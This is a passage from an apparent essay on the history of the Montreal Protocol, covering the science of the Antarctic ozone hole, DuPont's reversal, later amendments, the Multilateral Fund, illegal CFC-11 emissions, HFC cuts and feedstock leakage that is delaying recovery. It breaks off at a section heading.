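The rule on entry into force dealt with that problem by requiring members to account for two thirds of consumption. With ten identical countries, that means seven members, and at seven no member wants to leave and the other three want to join. Real early members also risked less than those in the example, because the trade limits came in gradually. Some gained from acting whether or not others joined, as the EPA estimated for the United States.

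Trade limits also have to be credible, since members lose trade too. It helped that manufacturers had good reason to want the limits enforced. Reinstein gave the example of refrigerators. Models without CFCs were then more expensive and needed thicker walls, so without an import ban, a country outside the treaty could have undercut American manufacturers in their own market.

World trade rules forbid discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, so the treaty exempted non-parties from its trade restrictions if they could show they were complying anyway. Reinstein remembered only Colombia benefiting from this. He also said that everybody eventually joined and that the parties never had to impose the restrictions.

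Thomas Bunge, a member of the German delegation, told Hoffmann that the trade rules brought in many countries very quickly (*Saving the Ozone Layer*, 2007). The rules put less pressure on the largest developing countries, China and India. Both could make CFCs themselves and sell them in an enormous home market, so exclusion would hurt them much less than it would hurt a small importer.

### How many countries signed

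Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but only 24 states and the European Economic Community signed it on 16 September 1987. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) lists 55 states that took part in the conference, so fewer than half of them signed that day. Greece and the Soviet Union signed later that year. When the signature period closed in September 1988, 45 states and the Community had signed.

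Dozens of developing countries attended the conference, and Egypt made a declaration on their behalf, but few of the largest were ready to commit. China, Brazil and South Korea took part but did not sign, and India sent only observers. Reinstein nevertheless remembered the developing countries, and the South Koreans in particular, as basically absent. The treaty entered into force on schedule on 1 January 1989, when 29 countries and the Community had ratified it, according to UNEP.

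## 1986 to 1992: Proof of the cause and the move to a full phase-out

Joseph Farman's team had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, but the chemistry they proposed was wrong, and by 1986 scientists were arguing over three explanations. Zurer (1987) described them in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*, an article in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News.

Linwood Callis, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and a colleague attributed the Antarctic ozone loss to the Sun. Electrons and protons from the Sun make nitrogen oxides at the top of the atmosphere, mostly near the poles, because the Earth's magnetic field steers the particles there. During the polar night the oxides would sink into the stratosphere and destroy ozone for three or four years. Solar activity had peaked in 1979, so the timing was about right. If they were correct, the air over Antarctica should have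 contained plenty of nitrogen oxides, and the ozone loss should have been greatest near the top of the stratosphere.

Other scientists thought that changes in air movement had thinned the ozone layer without destroying any ozone. Large waves in the atmosphere carry heat and ozone towards the poles, and Mark Schoeberl of NASA argued that these waves had weakened since 1979, perhaps because sea temperatures had changed. Returning sunlight in spring would then warm the very cold air over Antarctica and make it rise, and ozone-poor air from below would replace ozone-rich air. If so, instruments should find rising air with unusually large amounts of gases from the ground, such as nitrous oxide. Schoeberl's side also had a good argument against chlorine as the cause. Ozone had fallen as far north as 45° south, far from any polar clouds, and the temperature had fallen wherever ozone had.

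The polar clouds mattered because Susan Solomon, a chemist at NOAA, had proposed with Rowland and two others that reactions on cloud particles released chlorine from its reservoir gases. Their theory implied a lot of chlorine monoxide (ClO), very little nitrogen dioxide, and ozone loss that began at the altitude of the clouds when sunlight returned.

### From winter clouds to spring sunlight

The chlorine theory turned out to be right. The process begins in winter, when the lower stratosphere inside the polar vortex cools below about −80 °C and clouds form even though the air is extremely dry. These clouds were already forming in 1911, when the explorer Robert Falcon Scott admired one in a diary entry quoted in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Solomon, 1999), a review of the field. They did little harm to the ozone layer until industry added chlorine to the stratosphere.

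The reservoir gases hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO2) react quickly with each other on a cloud particle:

HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3

The chlorine gas (Cl2) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO3) stays in the particle. Other reactions on the particles turn more of the nitrogen oxides into nitric acid, which leaves less of the nitrogen dioxide that normally ties up ClO by turning it back into chlorine nitrate. Crutzen worked out the importance of this step on a flight home to Germany in early 1986, as he recalled in *Paul J. Crutzen* (edited by Crutzen and Brauch, 2016). He compared the chlorine and nitrogen compounds to two Mafia families whose feud protects the ozone. Brian Toon and colleagues in the United States had the same idea independently.

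Ozone is still fairly safe at this point, because chlorine gas does not attack it without light. When the Sun returns in late August, light splits the gas:

Cl2 + light → Cl + Cl

Each chlorine atom attacks ozone and becomes ClO, but the cycle described earlier then stalls, because free oxygen atoms are very scarce in the lower polar stratosphere. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina showed how the reaction could continue without them. Two ClO molecules combine, and sunlight breaks up the pair:

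ClO + ClO + M → Cl2O2 + M

Cl2O2 + light → Cl + ClO2

ClO2 + M → Cl + O2 + M

Both chlorine atoms are now free to attack ozone again:

2 × (Cl + O3 → ClO + O2)

The net result is:

2 O3 → 3 O2

Solomon attributes about 75 per cent of the ozone loss in the hole to this cycle and about 20 per cent to a similar one in which ClO reacts with bromine monoxide. The destruction slows when the air warms, because reactions on particles stop and chlorine returns to its reservoirs.

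The Arctic has such clouds too, but its air is less cold and, unlike Antarctica's, usually warms before the Sun returns.

### Why the loss was so sudden

Because the main cycle needs two ClO molecules to meet, its speed depends on the square of their concentration:

ozone molecules lost per second = 2 × k × [ClO]²

Here k measures how readily two ClO molecules combine, and the formula holds as long as there is enough sunlight to split the pairs quickly. Twice as much ClO destroys ozone four times as fast. Crutzen and Brauch add that the release of chlorine on the clouds also grows faster than the total amount of chlorine. If total chlorine rises by half and the active share rises from one half to three quarters, ClO rises to 2.25 times its earlier level and the cycle runs about five times as fast.

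The length of the season makes this more abrupt. With ClO at 1 to 1.3 parts per billion, as in the late 1980s, Solomon estimates that nearly all the ozone at about 20 km can disappear in 40 to 60 days. The rapid loss lasts about seven weeks, which is just long enough. With half as much ClO, the main cycle would run at a quarter of the speed and the bromine cycle at half, so ozone would be lost about 30 per cent as fast overall. Only a quarter to a third of the ozone at that height would be gone by the end of the season.

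The square law probably does not fully explain why the hole appeared so suddenly. In 1983 Jonathan Shanklin wondered whether the eruption of El Chichón was responsible for the low readings at Halley, and he was partly right. According to research that Solomon cites, sulphur from the volcano increased the surface area of the polar cloud particles, which probably explains why the hole deepened so sharply in the early 1980s. Without the chlorine, though, those particles would have had little effect on the ozone.

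Some clues to the mechanism existed before the hole was known. In 1978 the American scientist John Noxon reported that nitrogen dioxide drops steeply near the poles, and nobody could explain why. Solomon thinks that scientists might have predicted the hole if they had understood this drop better. Rowland had already begun to worry about reactions on surfaces, and in 1984 he presented work on one involving chlorine nitrate. These clues make the failure to foresee the hole look less inevitable than Crutzen thought, although predicting it would have required connecting Noxon's result with chlorine, cold clouds and a chemical cycle that nobody had yet discovered.

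### 1986: Looking up from McMurdo

In August 1986 Solomon led the first National Ozone Expedition to McMurdo, the main American station in Antarctica. Its sponsors included the Chemical Manufacturers Association, so the industry helped pay for research that might show its own product was destroying ozone. The teams used instruments on the ground to measure gases by the light and radio waves those gases absorb or emit, and sent up balloons to measure ozone and fine particles.

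The results ruled out the solar theory. Nitrogen dioxide levels inside the hole were the lowest Solomon's team had observed anywhere in the world, and the ozone loss occurred at altitudes of about 12 to 20 km, far below where Callis expected it.

The measurements also supported chlorine as the cause. A group from the State University of New York at Stony Brook estimated chlorine monoxide (ClO) at between 0.5 and 2 parts per billion, compared with a typical 0.01 in the lower stratosphere over North America. The air contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in total, so a large share of it was in a form that destroys ozone. Solomon's team found chlorine dioxide, which forms when ClO reacts with bromine monoxide. They had looked for it over Colorado without success.

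The case against the air-movement theory was weaker. David Hofmann's balloons showed fine particles sinking, and he joked that rising air could explain the hole only through "immaculate transport", which lifted ozone and nothing else. Jerry Mahlman of NOAA replied that particles are a poor guide because they sink through the air anyway. Some critics also distrusted the Stony Brook group's ClO measurements because the group had first reported very little nitrous oxide and then revised the figure upwards. All the instruments were also in one place. By June 1987 the two sides were shouting at each other at a scientific meeting.

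### 1987: Flying into the hole

A second expedition went to McMurdo in 1987, but the decisive measurements came from two NASA aircraft based at Punta Arenas in southern Chile. About 160 scientists, engineers and technicians stayed in the city. The project cost about $10 million, not counting instrument development, and the organisers put it together in little more than a year.

The ER-2, a modern version of the U-2 spy plane, carried 14 experiments into the hole at an altitude of about 20 km. Its one pilot switched on the instruments. The plane had a single engine, and a pilot who came down in the sea could not have survived more than a few minutes. The DC-8, a converted airliner, carried seven experiments and the scientists who ran them. It flew lower, at about 12 km, but could fly twice as far as the ER-2 and used a laser to map the ozone above it. NASA sent satellite maps to Chile within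 hours so that the team could aim its flights at the hole, which drifted around the pole about once a week.

James Anderson, a chemist at Harvard, built the instrument that measured ClO on the ER-2. It added nitric oxide to the incoming air to turn the ClO into chlorine atoms, then detected the light those atoms gave off under an ultraviolet lamp. On each flight the aircraft crossed from ordinary air into the vortex, so the same instruments measured both.

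On 23 August, a few days after the Sun returned, ClO rose steeply at the edge of the vortex. Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, report about 800 parts per trillion inside the vortex, where ozone was only about 15 per cent below normal. By 16 September roughly two thirds of the ozone at flight altitude inside the vortex had gone, as Rowland described in his Nobel lecture. The edge was ragged that day, and ozone fell each time ClO rose. According to *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic*, a paper on the same flights, peak ClO had reached 1,200 parts per trillion by 22 September.

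NOAA counts the measurements of 16 September among the most compelling evidence against CFCs, but they would not have been conclusive on their own. Air inside the vortex differs from air outside in many ways, so ClO and ozone could both change at the edge without either affecting the other. The August flight makes that explanation much less plausible. ClO was already high on one side of the same boundary and low on the other, but ozone was still close to normal on both sides. The ozone disappeared later, in sunlight, where ClO was high.

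The flights also largely settled the argument about air movement. Measurements of nitrous oxide and other long-lived gases showed that air inside the vortex was sinking. Schoeberl's side was right that ozone and temperature were linked, but had mostly reversed cause and effect. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so a spring with less ozone is colder, and there was little sign that Antarctic winters had cooled before the loss began. Rowland also answered the argument about loss further north, pointing out that droplets of sulphuric acid float throughout the stratosphere and that reactions on them can also release chlorine. Later measurements supported this.

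Weather remained part of the explanation, since the hole forms only in an isolated and very cold vortex. The 1988 hole was much shallower than the 1987 hole, although chlorine had not fallen. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) concluded that the measured amounts of reactive chlorine and bromine explained 60 to 100 per cent of the rapid ozone loss in September 1987. The lower end of that range left 40 per cent of the loss unexplained, but no rival theory could account for the chlorine monoxide (ClO) at all.

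### The loss over the northern hemisphere

The ozone hole was over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan.

NASA and four other agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986, with Robert Watson as chair. They were responding to two reports from 1985. One announced the discovery of the ozone hole, and the other used satellite data to argue that ozone was falling by about 1 per cent a year worldwide. The panel re-analysed nearly all the existing measurements instead of only reviewing papers about them.

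Earlier studies had found no significant northern loss, partly because of how they handled the data. Ozone varies much more from year to year in winter than in summer. Neil Harris and Rowland therefore split the long record from Arosa, in the Swiss Alps, into twelve records, one for each month. Several autumn and winter months had clearly lower ozone after 1970. They also compared consecutive 11-year periods at two American stations, which largely cancelled the effect of the solar cycle, and found winter losses there too. The panel extended the comparison to all 18 suitable northern stations, and every one had less winter ozone in 1976–1986 than in 1965–1975.

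After allowing for natural cycles, the panel found that average ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. The winter fall was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, more than the 0.8 to 2.0 per cent calculated with models. In his *Introduction* to the panel's report, Watson wrote that gases such as CFCs might have caused all or part of the northern decline. The panel was more definite about the Antarctic hole, which it attributed primarily to man-made chlorine.

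The panel also rejected the satellite trend of 1 per cent a year, because the earlier analysis had made the wrong correction for the decay of the satellite's instruments. The panel had been set up partly because of that mistaken trend. Rejecting the most alarming figure made the smaller one harder to dismiss.

### DuPont changes its mind

In February 1988, according to NJIT, three US senators reminded DuPont that it had promised in 1974 to stop making CFCs if they ever proved harmful, and asked it to stop. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in early March, five months after the leaders of the aircraft mission had announced their results. He wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

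The Ozone Trends Panel reported later that month. The following week, on 24 March, DuPont said it would work towards ending CFC production altogether. The company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, with sales of $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont's own analysis now suggested that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the 1987 treaty, even if governments halved the time allowed for the cuts.

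DuPont had other reasons to move. It expected to make substitutes, Congress was considering stricter limits, and the senators' letter had embarrassed it. Officials denied that the letter had mattered, but they left Robert Stafford, the senator who had instigated it, off their round of visits. These pressures had changed little since Heckert's refusal, but the evidence had changed, so the best explanation for the timing is the northern losses. The prospect of selling substitutes helps explain why the company could accept that evidence. DuPont gave no date for ending production, though it hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years.

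Rowland credits the northern ozone losses and the proof from Antarctica with rapidly changing the attitudes of CFC producers and many users. Governments soon changed their positions too. In September 1988, EPA head Lee Thomas called for a complete phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described as a major change of policy.

### London and Copenhagen

In 1989, four panels reported on science, environmental effects, technology and economics for the 1990 reassessment of the limits. That May, many governments declared support in Helsinki for ending CFC use by 2000 at the latest. In August, Mostafa Tolba presented slightly more lenient proposals of his own to a working group in Nairobi. He would have ended production by 2000 but allowed 5 per cent of consumption to continue until 2005.

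UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on the Nairobi session records where governments disagreed. Several wanted a faster phase-out of CFCs. Halons were harder to agree on, because one delegation knew of no effective substitute for protecting nuclear power plants and submarines. Another opposed any exemption for essential uses, since it might discourage the search for substitutes. Developing countries objected that they had done little to cause the problem and that more expensive substitutes would hurt them most. They wanted technical and financial help, and governments created a fund to provide it at the London meeting.

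The table shows the limits for developed countries before and after the two meetings. Each phase-out takes effect on 1 January of the year given and allows some exemptions, such as those for essential uses.

| Substance | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | Half by mid-1998 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze in 1992 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1994 |
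| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 1996 |

Carbon tetrachloride is mainly a raw material for making CFCs, and methyl chloroform is a solvent. Methyl chloroform lasts only about five years in the air, so limits on it lower its concentration quickly. Its concentration peaked in 1992 and then fell, while that of CFC-12 was still increasing. In Copenhagen, governments also set the first limits on methyl bromide and on HCFCs, the less harmful relatives of CFCs that industry was using as substitutes.

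Evidence of more severe ozone loss had emerged between the two meetings. According to a WMO timeline, a 1991 assessment found that ozone was declining year-round everywhere outside the tropics. Satellites then recorded new global lows in 1992, partly because particles from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines provided more surfaces for the reactions that release chlorine.

### Was the hole a warning shot?

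The ozone hole fits the definition of a warning shot better in 1988 than in 1987, because by 1988 scientists had strong evidence of its cause. The hole showed what chlorine could do to the ozone layer, but it did limited direct harm because few people lived under it.

The discovery's influence on the phase-out is also easier to trace than its influence on the treaty. It was one of the two reports that led agencies to set up the Ozone Trends Panel, and it prompted the expeditions that showed chlorine was responsible. It also cast doubt on the models whose small predicted losses had been the best argument for waiting. A 1989 World Meteorological Organization report, written to help governments revise the treaty, listed the models' shortcomings among its four main findings. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), Solomon called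 the hole "a huge wake up call" and recalled that some scientists had at first assumed the British team was wrong.

But the hole alone did not convince everyone. When Heckert refused, the evidence from Antarctica was already public. DuPont gave way only after researchers found a much smaller ozone loss over populated countries, which took a careful re-analysis of decades of routine measurements. After a warning shot, it may therefore take a good deal of research before the people who must respond accept that it concerns them.

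This history supports the near-miss reading more than the signing of the treaty does. Governments may well have agreed to limit CFCs based on a forecast, but they decided to abolish them only after scientists had measured the damage. If DuPont's calculation was even roughly right, the 1987 limits would not have been enough. However, the treaty's negotiators expected to learn more and had made its limits easy to tighten, which is a good argument for the success reading. Less than three years after signing the treaty, governments had replaced a 50 per cent cut with a phase-out, without having to negotiate a new treaty.

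## 1990 to 2026: How the treaty was carried out and what it achieved

Governments created the Multilateral Fund at the London meeting in June 1990. China and India had waited to join the treaty until they knew who would pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

Developed countries pay into the Fund roughly in proportion to their share of the United Nations budget. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money. Any vote needs a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can overrule the other group. Three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects.

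The Fund covers "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of new equipment to stop using CFC-12, but would have spent $200,000 on replacing old machines anyway. The incremental cost is $700,000. If a company from a developed country owns a quarter of the factory, the Fund deducts a quarter and pays $525,000. The committee also set ceilings on the cost per kilogram of CFCs replaced, which directed early funding towards the cheapest reductions.

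Chemical plants needed a different arrangement because their owners were giving up a business. The committee promised China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production in stages, and released each instalment only after auditors had checked the previous cut.

The Fund's budget is now shrinking. Governments agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026. For 2027–2029 the treaty's technology panel estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and the parties settled on $695 million. That is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate, and $335 million of it is carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate. The large unspent balance gives that view some support, but whatever the parties spend from it now will not be available in 2030–2032, when the panel expects needs of at least $1.1 billion.

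### Who decides which uses are essential

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on whether industry can replace a substance in each of its uses. Each of the panel's committees covers a field, such as foams or medical products, and many members work for companies that make or use the substances. These members know things that government officials don't, but they also have a conflict of interest. The panel requires members to disclose their interests, and governments make the final decision.

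In 1992 the parties agreed that a use of a substance is essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no alternative is technically and economically feasible. Even then, a country may make more of the substance only if existing stocks and recycling cannot supply enough.

Halons were an early test of this rule. Several governments asked to keep producing them after the 1994 ban. The panel advised against every request because halon recovered from old equipment could supply the remaining users, and the parties followed its advice. Exemptions for CFC asthma inhalers lasted for about two decades because companies had to reformulate each medicine and put it through clinical trials.

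### How electronics factories gave up CFC-113

Soldering a circuit board leaves a sticky residue of flux, the chemical that helps solder bond to metal. In the 1980s most manufacturers washed it off with CFC-113. American military specifications in effect required CFC-113, and civilian manufacturers in many countries followed the same specifications. Companies at first doubted that anything else would clean as well without damaging the parts.

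In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from terpenes, oily compounds found in orange peel. The EPA, the American military and manufacturers then tested alternatives against CFC-113 on standard circuit boards. Several cleaned at least as well, and the military changed its specifications to require a level of cleanliness instead of a particular solvent. Some factories switched to water and detergent. Others adopted fluxes that left so little residue that the boards needed no washing.

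AT&T, the Canadian company Nortel and other large users formed an association in 1989 to share these methods freely, and multinational companies took them to factories in countries such as Mexico and Thailand. Nortel reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal.

Electronics companies bought CFC-113 but did not sell it, so they had no revenue from it to protect and little reason to keep a better method secret. Refrigeration was harder because a refrigerator needs a working fluid, and the companies that sold the old fluids also sold the replacements.

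### Reporting, and what happens to countries that miss targets

Each country reports its production, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat every year. The treaty counts production as

amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Feedstock is a substance that a factory turns into another chemical. Governments must report it, but the treaty does not limit it.

A committee of ten parties examines cases where a country has missed a target. It usually asks for an explanation and agrees a timetable for returning to compliance, often with help from the Fund. The parties can also issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member.

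Russia was the most serious early case of non-compliance. In 1995 it said it could not meet the 1996 deadline for CFCs. The parties made aid depend on progress and restricted where Russia could export the substances, over its objections. Donors then paid to close its CFC plants, and production ended in 2000, almost five years late. This approach was lenient, but a harsher one might have led Russia to leave the treaty and keep its factories running.

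### Smuggling and methyl bromide

The ten-year delay let developing countries keep making CFCs legally long after other countries had to stop. Millions of American and European cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and a heavy American tax raised its price further. Recycled CFCs were still legal, and chemical tests could not easily tell them from new ones, so smugglers brought in new CFCs labelled as recycled. In the mid-1990s customs officials in Miami ranked smuggled CFCs second only to illegal drugs by value. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, estimated the worldwide illegal trade at 20,000 tonnes a year or more.

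In 1997 the parties agreed that every country must license its imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances. Licences let governments compare one country's exports with another's imports, and the trade shrank as people scrapped old cars and developing countries closed their own factories.

The exemptions for methyl bromide were legal but more generous than those for CFCs. Developed countries had to stop using the fumigant by 2005, except where its loss would cause "significant market disruption" and growers had no feasible alternative. This condition is much easier to meet than one based on health or safety. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to about 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption, largely for strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Its exemptions shrank to almost nothing over the next decade. Fumigating traded goods against pests remains fully exempt and still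 uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year.

### The illegal CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a chemist at NOAA, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Its concentration had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but after that it fell only about half as fast. A slower decline means either higher emissions or slower removal from the atmosphere. Two other observations suggested higher emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if a new source had appeared in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases.

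The team estimated the increase at about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than 2 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the main manufacturers made in 1985. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

That July, EIA investigators reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the source using measurements from two islands downwind of China, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the concentration jumped, they used weather models to work out where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. This explained roughly half of the global increase, and there were no stations in the right places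 to locate the rest.

China stepped up inspections and prosecutions. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level.

The CFC-11 production probably did little damage to the ozone layer because it stopped fairly soon. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that ten years of such production for foam would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years. If emissions had continued indefinitely at 67,000 tonnes a year, the delay would have been well over a decade.

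The treaty's reporting system did not detect the violation, because the governments' figures showed no problem. Atmospheric scientists found it about six years after it began, and they could trace it to particular provinces only because they had instruments nearby. After that, diplomatic pressure worked quickly.

### Production, membership and chlorine

The 2022 scientific assessment confirmed that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to UNEP (2022), though this figure leaves out feedstock. In September 2009 the Montreal Protocol and the Vienna Convention became the first UN treaties that every country had ratified. Chlorine in the lower atmosphere has been falling since the mid-1990s, and chlorine from HCFCs peaked in 2021, about five years earlier than scientists had projected.

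Year-to-year changes in the ozone hole are a poor guide to the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. The mass of missing ozone, one measure of the hole's severity, peaked that year at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, about 90 per cent of the record set in 2000. Chlorine had hardly changed between the two years, and NOAA attributes the size of the 2026 hole to unusually weak activity in August and September by the large-scale waves that usually disturb the polar vortex.

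To separate recovery from weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, used a method that climate scientists had developed to detect human influence on temperature. It relies on the pattern of change by month and height. Less chlorine should raise ozone mainly in spring, at the heights where cloud chemistry destroys it, whereas greenhouse gases produce a different pattern. In its simplest form, the method multiplies the expected trend by the observed trend for each month and height, then adds up the results:

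score = sum of (expected trend × observed trend)

A high score means the observations resemble the expected pattern. Researchers then calculate the same score for simulations with only natural variability, to see how often chance produces as good a match. *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, a summary of the research, reports 95 per cent confidence that natural variability alone cannot explain the observed pattern. Earlier studies had found signs of recovery, but MIT News describes this study as the first to show with high statistical confidence that the main cause was the fall in ozone-depleting substances.

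### When the ozone layer should recover

Scientists publish recovery dates for ozone and for the chlorine and bromine that destroy it. Outside the polar regions, ozone should return to its 1980 level before chlorine and bromine do, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. The dates for ozone come from the 2022 assessment, as reported by the WMO. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

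| What returns to its 1980 level | Expected year |
|---|---|
| Ozone outside the polar regions | 2040 |
| Ozone over the Arctic | 2045 |
| Ozone over Antarctica | 2066 |
| Chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes, as projected in 2006 | 2049 |
| The same, as projected in 2022 | 2066 |
| The same, if feedstock goes on leaking at the present rate | 2073 |

The chlorine date moved 17 years later between the 2006 and 2022 assessments. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study of the reasons, led by Megan Lickley of Georgetown University. Part of the change came from scientists correcting their estimates of how long the gases last and how much ozone they destroy. Old equipment also held more CFCs than previously thought, and factories were leaking more feedstock. Cheating played only a minor role, so most of the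 avoidable delay comes from emissions that the treaty allows.

### From CFCs to HFCs

Many users of CFCs switched first to HCFCs and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer. HFC-134a, for example, replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners. But over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases too, so the switch did not make things worse for the climate, but it created a problem that would grow with the demand for cooling.

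By 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). After seven years of negotiation and a final all-night session, the parties agreed in Kigali that October to cut HFCs in stages. Until then the treaty had covered only substances that deplete ozone. The legal basis was the Vienna Convention's duty to protect human health and the environment against adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

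| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developed | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and some others | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Each country's cuts are measured against its own baseline, and the treaty weights each HFC by its effect on the climate, much as it weights CFCs by their effect on ozone. The amendment allows some HFC use to continue because some equipment, such as aircraft fire suppression systems, still has no fully satisfactory substitute for HFCs.

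By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat expects the cuts to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The Multilateral Fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 developing countries for a total of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country.

HFC-23 is an exception. It is mainly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and the atmosphere contains more of it than governments' reported emissions would produce. At their November 2026 meeting the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis.

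### The feedstock exemption

The exemption for feedstock seemed harmless when governments accepted it. Experts in the 1990s thought that well-run factories leaked about 0.5 per cent of what they made. The most important feedstock was carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, and production of both was about to end.

Both assumptions turned out to be wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates typical leakage at 3.6 per cent, with 2.5 points from production, 0.5 from transport and 0.6 from conversion into the final product. For carbon tetrachloride, it estimates 4.3 per cent. At 3.6 per cent, the 2024 volume leaks about 19 times as much as the 2000 volume would have at 0.5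 per cent.

Some of the growth comes from efforts to solve other environmental problems. Factories use carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins, the short-lived gases that are replacing HFCs, so the Kigali Amendment increases demand for an ozone-depleting chemical. Factories also use HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues calculated when chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level under three assumptions about feedstock leakage. With no leakage from 2024, they would return in 2065. With 0.5 per cent leakage they would return in 2066, and at present rates in 2073, with a range of 2072 to 2077. Cutting leakage to 0.5 per cent, the rate experts assumed thirty years ago, would therefore remove nearly all of the delay. The forecast is uncertain because nobody knows the future demand for products made from feedstocks.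 If feedstock use kept growing at its recent rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years.

The parties have not yet added limits on leakage, but they could do so without giving up the products, which makes this problem much easier than the one they faced in 1987.

### Short-lived chemicals, rockets and satellites

The treaty also leaves out dichloromethane, a common solvent that breaks down within months. Most of it never reaches the stratosphere, but emissions are large. China's rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. If world emissions stayed at their 2019 level, Antarctic ozone would recover about five years later than it would with no emissions. Limits would remove only part of that delay, since nobody proposes to end all emissions immediately.

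Rocket exhaust puts soot, and in some cases chlorine, directly into the stratosphere. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* compared two rates of launch growth. With ambitious growth, ozone outside the polar regions would be 0.29 per cent lower, about as much as it has regained per decade since 1996. With conservative growth, the loss would be 0.17 per cent, but the margin of error includes zero.

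Satellites release aluminium oxide particles when they burn up on re-entry. These particles might provide surfaces for the reactions that release chlorine, as cloud particles do over Antarctica, but scientists are still working out how large the effect could be. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) lists space debris alongside feedstock among the threats to recovery. The Montreal Protocol controls the production and trade of listed chemicals, so it has no obvious way to regulate rockets or satellites.

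*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020), written after the CFC-11 discovery, urged governments to close the gaps in the treaty. Doing so depends on measurements, but the monitoring network is shrinking. The WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Large regions, especially in the global South, have never had enough stations to locate a source as precisely as those on Jeju and Hateruma did. At their meeting that November, the parties discussed new stations and stronger measures against illegal trade but did not reach agreement on either.

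## 1996 to 2021: What would have happened without the treaty

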